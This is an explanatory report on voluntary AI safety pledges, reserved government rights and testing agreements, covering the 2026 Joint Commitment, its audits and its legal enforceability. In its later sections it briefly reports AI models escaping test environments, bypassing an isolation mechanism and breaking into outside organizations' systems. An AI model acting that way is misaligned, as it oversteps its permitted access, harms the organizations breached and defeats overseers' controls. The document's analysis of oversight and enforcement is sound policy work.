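# Voluntary agreements and reserved rights in place of legal enforcement in AI oversight

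## What agreements and reserved rights replace

Governments can influence the release of an AI model without passing a law, issuing a formal order or going to court. On June 30, 2026, for example, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw a license requirement that had led the company to take two models offline for 18 days. Anthropic had made three commitments in return. Lutnick added that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. At about the same time, OpenAI, a rival developer, limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

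A voluntary agreement is a promise by a developer to a government, or an arrangement between them, that no law required. A reserved right is a power that a party is not using but says it may use later. Lutnick's letter combined the two. Both have a long history outside AI, and both replace older, more formal ways of binding a company.

### The ordinary forms of regulation

A government usually binds a company through a statute, a published rule, a license, an agency order or a court judgment. Each comes with some combination of a written text, stated reasons, a set procedure and a way to appeal, though rarely all four in full.

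A statute has a public text and applies to everyone it covers. The legislature follows a fixed procedure but does not have to give reasons, and a company that objects must lobby for an amendment or, in countries that allow it, ask a court to strike the statute down. A court judgment settles one dispute between named parties. The judge hears both sides and normally gives reasons, and the loser can usually appeal to a higher court. Agencies produce the other three forms, and in the United States the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets minimum standards for how they do it.

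An agency that wants to make a rule must first publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, giving its legal authority and the substance of the proposal. It then takes written comments from anyone interested and issues the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, and anyone interested can later petition the agency to change or repeal it. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* sets out these steps and their exceptions. Rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function are exempt from all these requirements, and an agency can skip notice and comment if it finds good cause and explains why.

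A license is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, and granting one can involve a lot of procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* sets out the licensing procedure for American exports. The bureau (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, must resolve each application or refer it to the President within 90 calendar days, not counting time spent on some steps, such as checks on the foreign recipient. Other departments can recommend refusal only if they give reasons and cite the law. If a department makes no recommendation within 30 days, BIS treats that department as having no objection.

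When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intends to refuse an application, it has five days to tell the applicant in writing. The notice must include the legal basis, the particular considerations behind the decision (so far as national security and foreign policy permit), any changes that might lead to approval, and the name of an official who can discuss it. The applicant then has 20 days to respond and, once the refusal is final, 45 days to appeal. Under BIS's *Part 756*, the appeal goes to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau. The Under Secretary need not grant a hearing, but must decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons. The refusal stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it.

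Despite this procedure, BIS can revoke any export license, in whole or in part, without notice. Reserved rights therefore also exist within the ordinary system. A company that holds a license has a written text and a record of how it was produced, but no guarantee that the permission will last.

An agency order decides a particular matter. The National Archives text defines it broadly as a final disposition in any matter other than rule making, including licensing. If another statute requires a decision "on the record" after a hearing, the agency must hold something close to a trial, usually before an administrative law judge whose tenure and pay the law protects. The parties can cross-examine witnesses, officials may not discuss the disputed facts privately with the judge, and the decision must rest only on the transcript and filings.

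The Administrative Procedure Act "prescribes virtually no procedures" for informal adjudication, by far the most common form of government action, according to *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure. Harrington and Sheffner (2021), in *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, likewise found that the vast majority of federal agency adjudications depart from the trial-like model. An agency that denies a written request in a proceeding must still give prompt notice and, in most cases, a brief statement of its grounds, under a provision reproduced by GovInfo.

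American law uses "adjudication" for almost any process that ends in an order, even a one-page refusal. For judging AI agreements, it is more useful to limit the term to a decision on a particular dispute, with stated reasons, by a court or by an agency following a set procedure. Even then, a fair comparison is with the order the agency would actually have issued, which might have been a short letter, not with a full trial.

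### Forms that stand in for them

Six kinds of arrangement commonly replace a rule or an order. The examples come from outside AI, and all but the last are hypothetical.

| Form | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | A company announces to a government, or alongside one, what it will do | A supermarket chain tells a health minister that it will cut the salt in its bread |
| Testing agreement | A company lets a public body or other evaluator examine a product that no law requires it to submit | A toy maker sends a new toy to a government laboratory before launch |
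| Informal request | An official asks a company to act, without issuing an order | A food inspector telephones a bakery and asks it to withdraw a batch |
| Conditional letter | An agency writes that it will refrain from some action, and on what conditions | A financial regulator writes that it will leave a payment service alone while the firm keeps customers' money in a separate account |
| Settlement with undertakings | A company and a public authority end an investigation or lawsuit, and the company undertakes to change its conduct | A gym chain under investigation promises a state attorney general that it will make memberships easier to cancel |
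| Commitment decision | A regulator formally makes a company's offered promises legally binding and closes the matter | The European Commission accepts promises from SAP, a software maker, about its support contracts |

The categories overlap. A settlement may include a testing agreement, and a letter may record a pledge. If a judge enters a settlement as a court order, a company that breaks it risks punishment for contempt. Without such an order, the authority has only a signed agreement and usually has to sue on it or revive the original case.

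How far a company can rely on an agency's advice letter depends on who issued it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, gives companies both formal Commission advice and staff advice. The Commission must give notice before it withdraws its formal advice, and a company that relied on that advice in good faith is protected from enforcement. Staff advice carries neither assurance. Soundboard companies had organized their business around a staff letter saying that the agency's rule on recorded telemarketing calls did not cover "soundboard" calls, in which an agent mixes live speech with recorded clips. In 2016 an FTC official withdrew that letter and wrote that the rule did cover these calls. The companies' trade group expected layoffs and sued, but a federal appeals court held by two votes to one that it could not review a staff letter, as Sheffner explained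 in *D.C. Circuit Rules FTC Opinion Letter Not “Final Agency Action”* (2018).

A commitment decision is much closer to an ordinary order. In September 2025 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, opened an investigation into whether SAP had abused a dominant market position. One concern was that SAP's terms could prevent customers from ending support for software they no longer used. SAP offered to change its terms. EU competition law required the Commission to let interested third parties comment before accepting the offer, a step known as a market test, as EU Reporter noted. The test ran from November to December 2025, and SAP revised its offer in response. The deal was announced on July 9, 2026, according to Foo's *SAP to make it easier for customers to switch, averts EU fine*. SAP's promises became binding even though the Commission never established that the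 company had broken the law.

### The power behind a promise

We can learn more about an arrangement from the power that backs it than from its name. Suppose a software company promises to tell the government about any serious security flaw within ten days, but takes thirty.

If a company breaks a promise that the government has no power to enforce, the government can criticize the company publicly, buy from another supplier or ask the legislature for a law. Customers and investors may also react. But breaking the promise has no legal consequences unless a general law, such as one against misleading consumers, covers it. Most public pledges are promises of this kind.

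Suppose instead that an agency could have restricted the company's exports but held back because of the promise. The late report then gives the agency a reason to impose the restriction. The agency decides for itself whether thirty days was a breach and whether the breach matters. The promise does not add to the agency's legal authority, so the restriction still needs a basis in statute, and if that basis is weak, so is the threat. The company may still prefer to keep its promise rather than find out whether the restriction would hold up. This uncertainty separates a promise made under a reserved right from a bare pledge, even when the two have identical wording.

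A statute can also make the promise itself enforceable. If SAP breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover without having to find a breach of the underlying antitrust rules, or charge it 5 percent of its daily turnover for each day of non-compliance, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts binding commitments by SAP to address competition concerns*. This simplifies enforcement because the regulator only has to show that SAP departed from the text. SAP also knows the most that a breach can cost.

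Statutes can also limit a regulator's freedom to change its mind. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75b*, a provision the EU added to its AI Act in 2026, the AI Office may reopen a case it closed with commitments on three grounds: a material change in the facts behind the decision, conduct contrary to the commitments, or incomplete, incorrect or misleading information from the company. Lutnick's letter, written by the official who holds the power rather than by legislators, has two similar triggers, but "should circumstances change" is looser than a material change in the facts behind a decision.

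Informal requests are the hardest to classify. A request from an official with no authority over the product is clearly a bare request. If the official could ban the product but does not mention that power, there is strictly no reserved right, because nobody has stated one, though the company may well behave as if there were.

### Standards and questions for comparing cases

Three standards help compare these arrangements with one another and with the forms they replace. Accountability is how far outsiders can see the terms of an arrangement and make the parties answer for them. Predictability is how well a developer or its customers can tell in advance what the government will allow. Challengeability is whether an affected person can get a court or other independent body to review the arrangement.

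An arrangement can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Anyone can read a supermarket's pledge to cut salt, but a shopper can't go to court if the bread stays as salty as before. A confidential agreement with precise terms may be predictable for the company that signed it but opaque to everyone else. How far a decision can be challenged also varies. When a court reviews an export control decision based on classified information, the government may show that information to the judge in private, so the company may have to argue against evidence it has never seen.

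To apply the standards to a particular case, one has to establish some plain facts:

1. Who promised? A company can bind itself, but a trade association may have no means of binding its members, and an executive's public remark may bind nobody.
2. To whom? The recipient may be a minister, an agency with power over the product, or a testing body with none. As the FTC's two levels of advice show, the rank of the official on the government's side can decide how long an assurance lasts.
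3. Is the text public? The Commission places the full SAP commitments in a public case register. Microsoft has posted on its own website the commitments that it gave the Commission in 2025 about its Teams software. Where only a press release or a leaked letter exists, outsiders have to rely on somebody's summary.
4. Who judges a breach? This may be the agency that received the promise, a court, or nobody. SAP's commitments run for ten years, and during that time a monitoring trustee reports regularly to the Commission, which keeps the power to impose fines.
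5. What follows from a breach? The answer may be embarrassment, the return of a restriction, a fine with a known ceiling or a lawsuit. A company can plan for a known ceiling more easily than for a restriction of unknown length.
6. Who can sue? The company that made the promise is only one candidate. Customers may lose a service, and competitors may think the terms too soft. In 2016 the EU's General Court considered a third party's complaint of that second kind, when Morningstar, a financial data company, argued that commitments by Thomson Reuters did not go far enough. It was only the second time that EU courts had ruled on the validity of such commitments, according to PYMNTS. The court upheld the Commission's decision and stressed its broad discretion, which left dissatisfied third parties with a right to sue and a high bar to clear.

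## Public pledges to governments, from 2023 to the 2026 Joint Commitment

American AI policy has relied on public pledges since July 21, 2023, when President Joe Biden's administration announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The administration also promised an executive order and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

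### The White House commitments of 2023

The companies promised to test their models before release, internally and with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, encourage outsiders to report flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images. They would guard their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who steals them run the model. They would publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits and safety tests. The remaining two promises, to prioritize research on social risks and to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, are so broad that it is hard to imagine a company breaking them.

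Even the promise to test left most of the details to the companies. It set no minimum number of outside testers and no passing score, and it did not require companies to withhold a model that did badly. In their news report on the announcement, O'Brien and Miller noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

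It was also unclear which models the commitments covered. The companies' promises about testing and reporting applied only to frontier models, a focus that Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* calls notable. The full text defined these as models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, with GPT-4 among the examples. The promises cover almost every large model released since then if "current" meant July 2023, but if the frontier moves, a company that stays slightly behind the leader never has to test or report under them.

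The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so the commitments arguably still stand. But the administration that received them left office in January 2025, and it is unclear who the companies would now answer to.

### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. Four more joined later.

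Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out how the company would assess severe risks and at what threshold it would consider them intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the 2026 Joint Commitment contains a comparable promise about release. Still, each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. It could also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

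The deadline at least let outsiders check whether signatories had kept their pledge. Several had published no framework when the Paris summit opened. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a draft that applied only to future models, and the company promised a revised version within three months. It missed that May 2025 deadline and published the finished framework in August.

Disputes about reports on individual models were harder to settle. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google called the March version experimental, and its critics disagreed with it about whether that version counted as a release. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it had kept them. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, released in April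 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report and published one in August, after researchers at rival companies criticized the omission.

Google and OpenAI could each interpret their promises in a way that meant they had not broken them. The British and South Korean governments had not set up a body to decide between such interpretations, so the disputes ended when a company published something or its critics stopped objecting.

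### Scoring the sixteen signatories

In 2025 a group of researchers tried to measure compliance with the White House commitments more systematically. They turned each of the eight commitments into a set of criteria and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The companies averaged a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent.

Scores varied widely even within individual commitments. At least one company scored 100 percent on six of the eight, and at least one scored zero on five. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest overall scores, each at least 60 percent. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher too, but this pattern overlaps with Forum membership because all six members were among the seven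 original signatories. Large developers also have more models to report on and more staff to write the reports, so the scores do not show that joining the Forum or signing early made a company more careful.

The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged about 54 percent.

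The zeros for eleven companies mean that outsiders had nothing on which to judge them, not that the companies left their weights unguarded, so the scores are evidence about accountability more than about security. A careful company has some reason to keep quiet, because describing its defenses in detail may help an attacker. Meta had also released the weights of many of its models, and the promise covered only unreleased weights.

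Scoring by disclosure works better for promises to publish. If a company promised a report on each major model, a missing report is a breach unless the model was out of scope. For testing, a high score can overstate what a company did. A company can earn credit by announcing that outside experts tested a model, even if the experts had three days and the company ignored their findings. The researchers could not demand internal records, so they could not check whether the disclosures were true. An auditor with access to the company could have checked, and the 2026 pledge did include auditors.

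### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

By late summer 2026, several developers had admitted serious security failures. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Mascellino (2026) recounted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

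On September 29 President Donald Trump hosted the leaders of six companies at the White House, where they signed a document titled both the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Trump also signed, and he posted the document on Truth Social. It was two pages long, and one page was for signatures. Every company except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both in 2023 and in Seoul, were not among the six.

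The text describes "four layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) set out almost in full:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
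2. An internal team. The company gives a team the authority to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

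The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them.

The external auditor checks a company's controls against the company's own intentions, and the text does not require it to judge whether those intentions are adequate. For example, a developer might design its monitors to flag any attempt by a model to contact an outside server. If the auditor confirmed that the monitors catch every attempt, the company would pass, even if a model had been collecting passwords inside the company's own network. The 2023 commitments were vague, but they had outside experts test the models themselves.

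The public may also learn very little from the audits, because the auditors report to the board committee. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence, but they did not promise to publish the audits, a summary of them or the auditors' names. The companies had made firmer promises about publication in 2023 and in Seoul. A company also chooses and pays its financial auditor, but the law requires listed American companies to use auditors who meet independence rules and to publish the auditor's opinion. The Joint Commitment has no equivalent rules and does not define "independent".

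The text contains no deadline, no penalty for a breach and no procedure for deciding whether a breach has occurred. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism, and Mascellino reported that the agreement created no new regulatory requirements.

It is also unclear how much the companies had to change. They had already adopted several of the practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). These included controls meant to stop models from breaking into other systems, which had already failed at least once. OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

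The internal team and the board committee may matter more. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Staff who can take a warning to independent directors can bypass executives who want to ship a product. This helps only if the directors act on the warning, and outsiders would have no record showing whether they did.

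### A "morally binding" promise

Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally binding". He also compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The comparison to a constitution does not fit very well, because a constitution normally creates institutions that can decide whether someone has broken it.

"Morally binding" most naturally means that the companies ought to keep their word but no court will make them. The promise might still have some practical force, because six executives signed it in public beside a President who can award contracts, impose export restrictions and criticize a company in front of a large audience. Breaking it would embarrass him as well as them. But whether he would punish a breach depends on his mood and his other interests, so a developer cannot know the penalty in advance. He may also not want to announce that his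 own accord has failed.

The sentence about future laws is weaker than a reserved right, because Congress would have to pass any new statute. Duball described Congress as deadlocked and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. Basu read the sentence as preserving the possibility of a tougher regime, which is fair, but Congress could already create one without it.

The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei, their most prominent advocate of slowing development, told reporters that the pact was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the President's leadership, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

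In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the document "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard of self-regulation, but held that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. There is a reasonable case for that position, since companies can revise a voluntary standard at their next meeting, while legislation moves slowly. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the legislative proposals of an earlier House task force on AI.

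Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsweek objected to morality as a tool of regulation because it is perhaps the last word one might associate with corporate boardrooms. Pascal's argument is stronger because it does not depend on the executives' characters. Even a conscientious company loses ground if it delays a model for an audit and its rivals don't delay theirs, and the Joint Commitment gives it no assurance that they will. Regular meetings among the six companies may reduce this problem a little if they lead to common standards that each company can see the others following.

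### Deadlines and auditors since September

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it had acquired. At the meeting, the task force set a deadline for hiring external auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

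The companies have until December 31, 2026 to hire auditors. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The date for the minimum oversight standards is January 31, 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that cited the White House.

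These dates make the pledge much easier to check, because "robust internal controls" can mean almost anything, while having an auditor by January 1 is a simple matter of fact. The order of the dates is a little awkward, since an auditor hired at the end of December may have to wait a month for the minimum standards or begin by using its own. Some signatories may also be able to meet the first deadline with their existing contracts with private evaluators. Whether that would add any scrutiny depends on the terms of those contracts.

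Some of the same companies signed another pledge in December 2026. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible AI development. The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III had convened in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organizes conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. Neither the King nor the foundation has any power over an AI model, so the principles depend almost entirely on the signatories choosing to follow them.

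### Whether a court could enforce a pledge

The general laws most likely to give a pledge legal force in the United States are contract law, consumer protection law and securities law.

Contract law is the least promising way to enforce the Joint Commitment. An American contract normally needs an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something to get what the other offers. In the Joint Commitment, the companies promise controls and audits, and the government promises nothing in return. Courts can also refuse to find a contract where the parties have shown that they did not want legal consequences, and a company's lawyers would quote Trump's phrase "morally binding" to argue this. The fallback is promissory estoppel, under which a court can enforce a one-sided promise if someone reasonably relied on it and injustice would otherwise follow. A hospital that bought an AI system because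 of the pledge might try this argument, but it would have to show that it had relied on a page of general language and that the promise was definite enough to rely on.

Even if the pledge were a contract with the government, members of the public would still have difficulty enforcing it. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let a county that ran health facilities sue drug makers for overcharging under pricing agreements the companies had signed with the federal government. Benefiting from the agreements did not give the county a right to enforce them. The decision shows how reluctant courts are to let outsiders enforce a promise made to the government. It does not settle the matter for every pledge, because these agreements carried out a federal statute that left enforcement to the government.

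Consumer protection law is a better fit because it does not require a contract. The FTC can act against a company that makes a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency has used this power to enforce voluntary promises before. Under the Safe Harbor program, American companies could choose to certify publicly that they followed European privacy principles, but a company that did so and then ignored the principles was deceiving its customers. In 2011 the FTC accused Google of this over Buzz, a social network it had built into Gmail, and Google settled.

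An AI company that advertised independent audits and had none would be in a similar position. The case would be much harder if the company had hired an auditor who did poor work, or had controls that turned out not to be "robust", because courts tend to treat vague praise of one's own product as sales talk. A company's statement that it has an auditor is a factual claim that can be false, so the December deadlines may increase the companies' legal exposure more than the accord itself did.

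The FTC might not pursue even a strong case. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC's statute, so the decision belongs to the agency, whose leaders the President appoints. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, an omission Duball found notable. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It normally obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

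State false advertising law offers another route. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court allowed a private citizen to sue Nike over public statements defending the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that false advertising law could apply even though Nike had made some of the statements in letters to newspapers and universities, not in advertisements. The case settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. California voters have since limited private suits of this kind to plaintiffs who have lost money or property.

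Investors could sue under securities law if a company misled them about its safety practices. They would generally have to prove that the statement was important to investors, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Courts have often dismissed such suits when the statement was an aspiration. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had defrauded its shareholders by promoting a code of ethics that its chief executive then violated. Suits over statements that include numbers are more likely to succeed. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, a court let shareholders pursue a suit over the company's statements about its safety record, including its reported injury rates, and the case settled for $265 million.

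The risk is greater for a company about to sell shares to the public. If the formal offering document contains an important false statement, buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic was preparing an offering when it signed the Joint Commitment. Its leaked prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and such warnings make it harder for investors to argue later that they were not told of the danger. The warnings would protect a company less if it had described an audit that never took place.

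A pledge could also matter in a negligence lawsuit that doesn't allege a broken promise, because courts often accept an industry's own standards as evidence of what counts as reasonable care. The six companies have declared in writing that these controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", so a signatory that skipped them would find it awkward to argue that a careful developer could do without them. Other claims don't depend on any pledge. For example, the class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach relies partly on a California law against unauthorized computer access.

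The most direct way to make a pledge enforceable in the United States may be for a company to copy it into a document that state law already covers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows that framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The four layers remain only a promise made at the White House unless a signatory writes them into its California framework, in which case it would face a legal penalty for falsely claiming to follow them.

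## Testing agreements with government institutes and private evaluators

The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment have until December 31 to hire outside auditors, and they have precedents to draw on. Government institutes and private groups have examined unreleased AI models under voluntary agreements since at least 2023. These agreements are more specific than the pledges because they give a named tester something to examine. Few outsiders have read the terms that determine how much the public learns from them.

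### How a testing agreement works

A government institute usually signs a memorandum of understanding with the developer, which records what each side intends to do but normally creates no legal obligations. A private evaluator is more likely to sign a contract with a confidentiality clause, which the developer can enforce in court. The evaluator may therefore have firmer legal duties than the developer it is testing.

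The developer then provides access, usually to a nearly finished model running on its own servers, so the weights never leave the company. It may also supply a version with fewer safeguards, which lets the tester measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of answers that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute collected from AI companies, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Early access matters because a tester that gets a model a few days before launch can run only the tests it has ready, and by then the company has usually set the launch date.

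The two sides also agree on what to test. Government institutes focus on dangers the state has expertise in, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while several private groups specialize in testing whether models deceive people or evade supervision. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. These claims are usually the developer's own, so a danger the developer has made no claim about may go untested.

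The tester shows its findings to the developer first. It generally keeps its methods and test questions, but the confidentiality clause covers what it learned about the model. The public often gets only a few paragraphs in the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings there "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides what is possible and relevant.

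If the results are bad, the tester can urge the company to delay the release but can't stop it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that METR, a nonprofit that has tested models for several leading developers, had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Unlike a private evaluator, a government institute can take its findings to an agency that has power over the company. The American institute is in the same department as BIS, and its tests of Anthropic's Fable 5 model played a part in the 2026 export dispute.

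### The agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under these, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would suggest safety improvements in cooperation with its British counterpart. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and shifted its focus toward national security. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI.

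Agreements without legal force can evidently last, since these outlived the administration that made them. Through them, the government sees new capabilities early, and the developers get free testing by people with security clearances, along with some goodwill in Washington.

The text of the agreements is secret, and CAISI's public announcements leave out what counts as a major model, how many days of access CAISI gets, whether a developer can refuse a particular test and whether CAISI can publish a finding over a developer's objection. The 30-day access window that the government introduced in 2026 belongs to a separate federal framework. Anyone can request the agreements under the Freedom of Information Act, but an agency may withhold confidential commercial information, and in 2019 the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use.

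The institute's publications give some idea of what the agreements permit. In late 2024 the American and British institutes released joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Both reports came out after the models were on sale, so customers could not have used them to decide whether to buy at launch. CAISI has also published detailed evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. Anyone can download the weights of those models, so CAISI did not need an agreement to test them or the developers' consent to criticize them.

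A company that skipped CAISI's tests would face no known penalty, and a customer or rival who objected would have no grounds to sue. But the Commerce Department has other powers over AI companies, so a developer might not want to disappoint it.

### The agreements with the British institute

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. The agreement was vague enough that, by the following spring, most of these developers had reportedly not given the institute early access. They gave it early access more regularly from late 2024.

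UK AISI is not a regulator. Under the evaluation approach it published in early 2024, it provides a second check but does not certify any model as safe, and the developer decides whether to release the model. It publishes selected results and withholds commercially sensitive or national security material.

The British government has been more open about its agreements with AI companies than the American one. In 2025 it published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, both expressly non-binding. They deal largely with the use of AI in public services and the economy, and add a general promise to build on the companies' existing work with UK AISI. They do not specify which models the institute may test, how long it will have access or what rules apply to publication. The memoranda therefore show that the companies have promised to cooperate, but not what would count as breaking that promise.

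### The American request about British tests

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traced the story to a Politico report of September 24, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

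Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute. When it announced the model, the company limited access to a group of American organizations and said it was working with the government to include more partners, some of them abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI. Anthropic and OpenAI both declined to comment on the request, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic was complying with it and how much it was acting out of its own caution.

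The National Cyber Director cannot license exports or ban a model, and nobody is known to have threatened the companies. But they had reason to agree without a threat, because three months earlier the government had stopped Anthropic from providing its latest models to any foreign national. Although no official publicly reserved the right to do so again, a developer's lawyers would surely have considered the export rules before saying no.

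There is a reasonable case for giving the United States access first. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, each additional organization that holds it increases the risk of a leak, and the US government may want time to repair its own systems. A published rule could have served that purpose, and Britain would have known how long it had to wait. Britain could not insist on better terms because the companies had never been obliged to give it access.

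The administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The public learned of both the request and its withdrawal from newspapers. Without a published text, a developer can't show anyone that it has permission, and UK AISI can't tell whether the permission covers the next model. The White House could also repeat the request at any time.

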